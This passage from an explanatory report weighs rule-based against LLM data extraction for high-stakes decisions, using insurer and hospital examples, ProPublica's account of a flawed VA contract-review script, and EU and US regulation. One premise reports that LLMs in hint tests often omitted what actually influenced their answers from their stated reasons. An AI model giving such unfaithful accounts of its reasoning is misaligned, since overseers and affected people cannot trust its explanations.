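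Trooskens and colleagues give an example that uses rules both to check an LLM's output and to act on it. An insurer must decide whether to pay for a diabetes drug. The LLM extracts a few facts from the patient's notes, and ordinary code then applies the insurer's criteria. If the LLM returns a blood-sugar value (HbA1c) outside the range from 3 to 20, the code sends the case to a person. But the code approves payment whenever the LLM reports type 2 diabetes, and a range check can't catch a wrong answer there because the field is yes-or-no.

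## Accountability when extracted data decides something important

An extraction error in a research database may only shift an average, but when an official or a program acts on an error, somebody can lose money or treatment. Suppose a life insurer extracts diagnoses from applicants' medical records, and one record contains the line "Family history: father, severe alcohol use disorder". The extractor stores the disorder as the applicant's own, and the insurer turns her down. Both an LLM and a pattern that ignores section headings could make this mistake.

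### Four demands

To be accountable for an extraction system, the insurer needs four things: a record of what the system did, an explanation it can give the applicant, a way to correct the error wherever it was repeated, and someone responsible for the result.

| Demand | Rules | LLM extractor | Rules first, then an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Rule version and lineage; a rerun normally gives the same entry | Prompt, model version and raw reply; a rerun may give a different entry | Either, if each entry names the component that produced it |
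| Explanation | The words in the record and the patterns that matched them | The words, if the system stores a quotation; the cause only after tests | Depends on the component |
| Correction | Edit a rule and compare all outputs | Edit the prompt, rerun the documents and check for side effects | Depends on the component |
| Someone who answers | The insurer | The insurer, though a provider may control the model | The insurer, with the same complication |

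Rules written by an LLM belong in the same column as hand-written ones, as long as only the rules run on the applicants' records.

Any system can log its extractions if its developers planned for it, but an auditor may also want to repeat an extraction a year later. The insurer can rerun its old rules on the original record, but the provider of a closed LLM may have retired the version that produced the entry. In that case the auditor can still read the stored reply, but nobody can run further tests to find out why the model gave it.

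The applicant needs less of an explanation than a developer does. If the insurer shows her the entry and the line it came from, she can point out that the line is about her father, without knowing anything about patterns or parameters. An LLM extractor that stores checked quotations can provide this information. Quotations help much less if the system missed something in her favour, such as a later note that a disorder was in remission, because a missing entry has no quotation.

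A clerk can correct her entry in a minute with either system. Finding the other applicants with the same problem is harder. With rules, the insurer can list every entry that the faulty pattern produced. An LLM has no such pattern, but if the system stored the position of each quotation, a program can search for those under the heading "Family history". If the insurer doesn't store positions, it loses much of this ability with either kind of system.

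Only a person or an organisation can be held accountable for the result, because software cannot apologise, pay compensation or change the procedure. Rules make it a little easier to assign responsibility within an organisation, because each rule can have an author and a history of changes. With an LLM, the fault may lie with the prompt writer, the model's provider or the employee who approved the entry, and the organisation may not be able to tell which.

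### The argument that high stakes call for rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using black-box models and then trying to explain them. Rudin expects this to perpetuate bad practices and possibly cause catastrophic harm, and recommends designing models that people can interpret from the start. The examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Applied to extraction, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

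1. Some extracted entries matter so much that even one error may be too many.
2. People who act on such an entry, or suffer from it, need to know why the system produced it.
3. An explanation constructed afterwards for a black box may not give the real reason.
4. People can read rules but cannot read an LLM's parameters.
5. Developers can make rules about as accurate as an LLM.
6. Developers should therefore use rules for these entries.

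The third premise has good support, since LLMs in tests with hints often left what actually influenced their answers out of their stated reasons. The fourth is broadly true, although the earlier example of eight conflicting rules for names shows that readable rules can produce surprising results.

The fifth premise is the weakest for extraction. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general version of this claim, that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. This is a claim about what developers can achieve, so it has to be tested on each task. In the direct comparisons, it held for heart rates in patients' messages but failed badly for illness onset dates in Japanese clinic notes. Better rules might have come closer to the LLM on those dates, but nobody has shown that they would match it.

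The same work allows black boxes where they are "absolutely necessary" and criticises most people for never trying to build an interpretable model. On this reading, a team may use an LLM to extract an important field, but only after finding out how well rules do on it. An LLM can now draft a set of rules in minutes, so teams have less excuse for not trying them.

### The cost of what rules miss

The first premise also counts against rules. If one missing entry may be too many, a system that misses more entries needs a strong justification, however readable it is. In an invented example, a hospital's notes record 1,000 penicillin allergies. Rules extract them with 80% recall and 98% precision, and an LLM does so with 95% recall and 93% precision.

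| | Rules | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies found | 800 | 950 |
| Allergies missed | 200 | 50 |
| False allergies added | 16 | 72 |

The LLM misses 150 fewer allergies than the rules but adds 56 more false ones. The rules do less harm overall only if a false allergy is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a missed one (150/56). This is unlikely, because a missed allergy can lead to a dangerous prescription, while a false one usually leads a doctor to choose another antibiotic. For the life insurer's applicants, a false diagnosis could be more harmful than a missed one, since it can lead the insurer to refuse them cover. In court judgments, misses are again more harmful, because a missed name reveals a person's identity, whereas an unnecessary deletion only makes the text harder to read.

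The hospital could further reduce the LLM's 72 false entries by having somebody check each entry against the notes. This check would not catch the rules' 200 omissions, because an omission leaves no entry to check.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where people do not fully understand the causes, evidence that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its results. Much medical knowledge is incomplete in this way, London argues. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they could observe that it worked.

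London also quotes an older point by Swartout about expert systems, which were programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. Swartout distinguished describing what such a system did from justifying it by the principles of its field. A rule can therefore be traceable but unjustified, as the insurer's false entry shows. The entry's lineage shows that a pattern matched "severe alcohol use disorder", but it gives no reason for treating a diagnosis anywhere in the record as the applicant's own, and there is no good reason to do so.

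London's argument is persuasive as advice on choosing a system, but it is less useful to the person whose entry is wrong. Knowing that the extractor is right 97% of the time does not help the applicant. The comparison with aspirin is also limited. A doctor can see whether a patient's pain goes away, but an omission from a database gives no visible sign, and accuracy measured at one hospital may not hold at the next. London's defence therefore applies only if somebody keeps testing the system.

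### What a human reviewer can and cannot check

People can check an extracted value against the document it came from. To find out whether a record contains a diagnosis of severe alcohol use disorder, a clerk who has never heard of LLMs can open the record and look. Many of the models in the debate about black boxes instead make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the right answer on the day of the decision, so people can only examine the reasoning. The ability to check the source is the best reply to the argument for rules, because it lets people catch errors without understanding the system.

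The reply works best for values that appear in the text. It works less well for a calculated date, where the reviewer must repeat the calculation, and worse still for a field such as "essential service", where two careful readers may disagree.

Checking for omissions takes much longer than checking entries. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 records of 1,000 words each, with one extracted diagnosis per record. Comparing an entry with its quotation takes perhaps 15 seconds, or 42 hours for all of them. To make sure the system missed nothing, somebody must read every record in full. At 250 words a minute this takes 667 hours, so the extractor would save hardly any work.

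A quicker option is to read a random sample. If someone reads 300 records in full, which takes 20 hours, and finds no omissions, the share of all records with an omission is probably below 1%. This helps in judging the system, but up to about 100 of the 10,000 applicants could still have an incomplete file, and reading the sample does not reveal which ones.

Reviewers also tend to trust automated output too much, which researchers call automation bias. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes how this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them to. The FDA adds that the bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

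A reviewer at the insurer could easily make both errors. They might see "severe alcohol use disorder" in both the entry and the quotation, and approve the entry without scrolling up to the heading "Family history". They might also see an empty field and move on. A quotation speeds up checking partly by narrowing what the reviewer looks at, so the screen should also show the heading and the surrounding lines.

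An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding entries it knows are wrong to their queue. If the extractor gets 2% of 10,000 entries wrong and the reviewers catch half of these errors, 100 wrong entries remain. The same calculation applies to rules, whose errors also look like valid entries. Human review therefore weakens the argument for rules mainly where entries are wrong, and only if the organisation gives its reviewers enough time and checks that they notice errors.

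### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025, a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used an LLM to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare to former soldiers. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, and had no experience of government or healthcare. An executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA says it has 76,000. Lavingia finished the first version of the script on the second day of the job. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and some of the results, and published its findings in June.

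The script sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first request was an ordinary extraction task. According to the prompt text that ProPublica published, it asked for ten fields:

- the contract number, and that of any parent contract
- a description and the vendor's name
- the total value, the value for the 2025 financial year and the amount still to pay
- the contracting officer's name
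- whether the document was a modification, and whether it was a type of contract with no fixed quantity.

The model was to write "Not found" for anything missing. The second request was to determine whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it.

The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica reports that in some cases the script had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending, so the script did not need to extract them. A few lines of code could also have exposed the problem by listing values that recurred unusually often. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

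The wrong values may not have caused the recommendations, because in the published prompts the second request contains the contract text again, not the fields extracted by the first. Both requests used only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, and ProPublica reports that these opening pages gave little more than a summary of the contract. The script still flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

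In one case, the model returned "Not found" for every field and then labelled the contract munchable, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The prompt listed maintenance of critical medical equipment among the services to keep, but the model had apparently extracted nothing to which it could apply that instruction. A simple rule that sent any contract with ten empty fields to a person for review would have prevented this recommendation.

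The prompt also exempted compliance audits, yet the model flagged many of them as "soft services". ProPublica found corrections in the prompt only for contracts the model had failed to flag, and none for contracts it had flagged wrongly.

Lavingia put a version of the script on the code-sharing site GitHub in late March and called this transparency. Anyone could read the instructions, but they would find answers to only some of the questions an outsider might have.

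| Question | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|
| How much of each contract did the model receive? | The code |
| Did the instructions define their terms? | The prompt, which left "core medical/benefits" and others undefined |
| Did the model extract the right values? | The leaked results, compared with contract records |
| Why did the model flag a particular contract? | Only the model's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
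| Did the VA cancel the contract? | Public contracting websites and interviews |
| Who decided to cancel it? | No clear answer |

GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), an account by a network of investigative journalists, shows how much the reporters depended on the tool's results, which an inside source gave them along with the code. With only the script from GitHub, they could have predicted that the model would make mistakes but could not have named the affected contracts.

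The final decisions were even harder to trace. Lavingia said no contract ended "without human review", and the VA said its staff had reviewed everything on the list. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica they could not see who had made the final decision on specific contracts. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, in at most 255 characters. It is unclear whether they had more time to check the script's list. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but this does not prove the script caused the cancellations. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

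The script appears to have fallen short of all four demands. It left a partial record, and the public saw all of that record only through a leak. Some contractors wrote to Lavingia to ask why they had lost their contracts, which suggests that nobody had told them. Staff corrected individual values, but the prompt's corrections went in only one direction, and it remained unclear who was responsible.

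Rules would have solved only part of this. A pattern for the contract value could also have picked the wrong number from a page with several, though its lineage would have shown which number it took and from where. Nobody could have written a pattern for "multiple layers removed from veterans care", a phrase the prompt relied on heavily, but trying to write one would have forced somebody to decide what it meant. By the end of 2026, a current model could read the contracts in full and would probably confuse fewer numbers, but it would be no better able to show who at the VA had made a decision.

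### What EU law requires

Most of the obligations in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these obligations in July 2026. The table shows the obligations most relevant to accountability, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them.

| Obligation | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| The system automatically logs events | 12 | 2 December 2027 |
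| Users can interpret the output | 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| People can oversee the system and override it | 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Organisations using the system keep the logs for at least six months and appoint competent overseers | 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| People affected by a decision can obtain an explanation | 86 | 2 August 2026, in form |

The first four obligations apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

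The 2026 amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, so the Act's general starting date applies. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define these do not apply until December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right.

An extraction step can be high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding on public benefits, selecting job applicants and pricing life insurance. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which seems to describe information extraction.

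The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. Components that together influence a decision about an individual count as one system. A procedural step remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. Under the draft, adding human review alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The life insurer's LLM extractor would therefore be high-risk, because its entries help decide who gets cover. A tool that removes names from court judgments before publication would not be, since the Act's preamble treats this as an ancillary administrative task.

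None of these articles requires an extractor to use rules. Article 12 requires logs, which an LLM extractor can provide by storing its prompts and replies, and Article 13 concerns whether people can interpret the output, not whether they can read the mechanism. Simple rules may even fall outside the Act, because its preamble excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. The boundary is not sharp, because the 2026 amendment lists symbolic AI and expert systems among the types of AI system, and a rule-based extractor may contain a trained parser or patterns written by an LLM. Still, an insurer that used only simple hand-written patterns might have no duty under the Act to keep logs, even though those patterns could make the same mistake about the applicant's father.

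The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

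The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to contest the decision. A company must explain even a complex system. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

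Neither kind of extractor meets this standard perfectly. Giving the applicant 1,000 rules would not meet it, although a developer could use the rules to write a short, accurate explanation. An LLM's explanation of its own output might not describe what was actually applied. Deletion tests come closer to the Court's suggestion. If the diagnosis disappears when the insurer removes the line about the father, the insurer can tell the applicant that this line led to the refusal.

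The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An extractor does not usually make such decisions. However, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, the insurer's extraction step could fall under the right if staff refuse applicants based on an entry nobody has checked. It probably does not if a person reads the record and makes a real decision.

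However the decision is made, a separate part of the GDPR lets people ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them, including extracted data, and have errors corrected. The Court of Justice of the European Union pointed to this right of access as the way to check whether data are accurate. For somebody with a false diagnosis on file, that right may be more useful than any explanation of the extractor.

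### US rules on clinical software

In the United States, software that helps doctors decide on treatment may count as a medical device, which brings it under FDA regulation. The FDA guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, explains which software avoids this. It must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
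- it supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgement
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

An extractor can meet the first criterion if it reads a radiologist's written report, but not if it measures a tumour on the scan itself. The fourth criterion matters most for accountability. The FDA recommends describing in plain language the method and how the developer tested it, and showing the professional the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected input. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional has no time for review.

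To meet the fourth criterion, a program that extracts a patient's diagnoses and allergies from notes and suggests suitable drugs could show the doctor each extracted fact beside the passage it came from. Under the guidance, the program can use machine learning instead of rules, but the basis for its recommendations should be clear "regardless of the complexity of the software". The inputs behind those recommendations should also not omit material information. A readable rule-based extractor that often missed allergies might therefore fit the guidance less well than an LLM that found them. The guidance is not aimed at extractors that only fill a research database, since they make no recommendations about a patient's care.

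The guidance is not legally binding, and software that fails the criteria is not illegal but remains subject to device regulation. Another US requirement may be abolished. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers of certified health software had to provide "model cards" disclosing details of any predictive tools they supplied with it, including those based on AI. The responsible agency, ASTP/ONC, proposed removing this requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The existing requirement covered only disclosure, not how a tool should work.

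None of these rules would have covered the Veterans Affairs script. The clinical guidance did not apply because the script gave no advice on treating patients. Even in the EU, it would probably not have counted as high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III does not list cancelling supplier contracts. Yet losing a maintenance contract for ceiling lifts can affect patients as directly as a wrong entry in their records.
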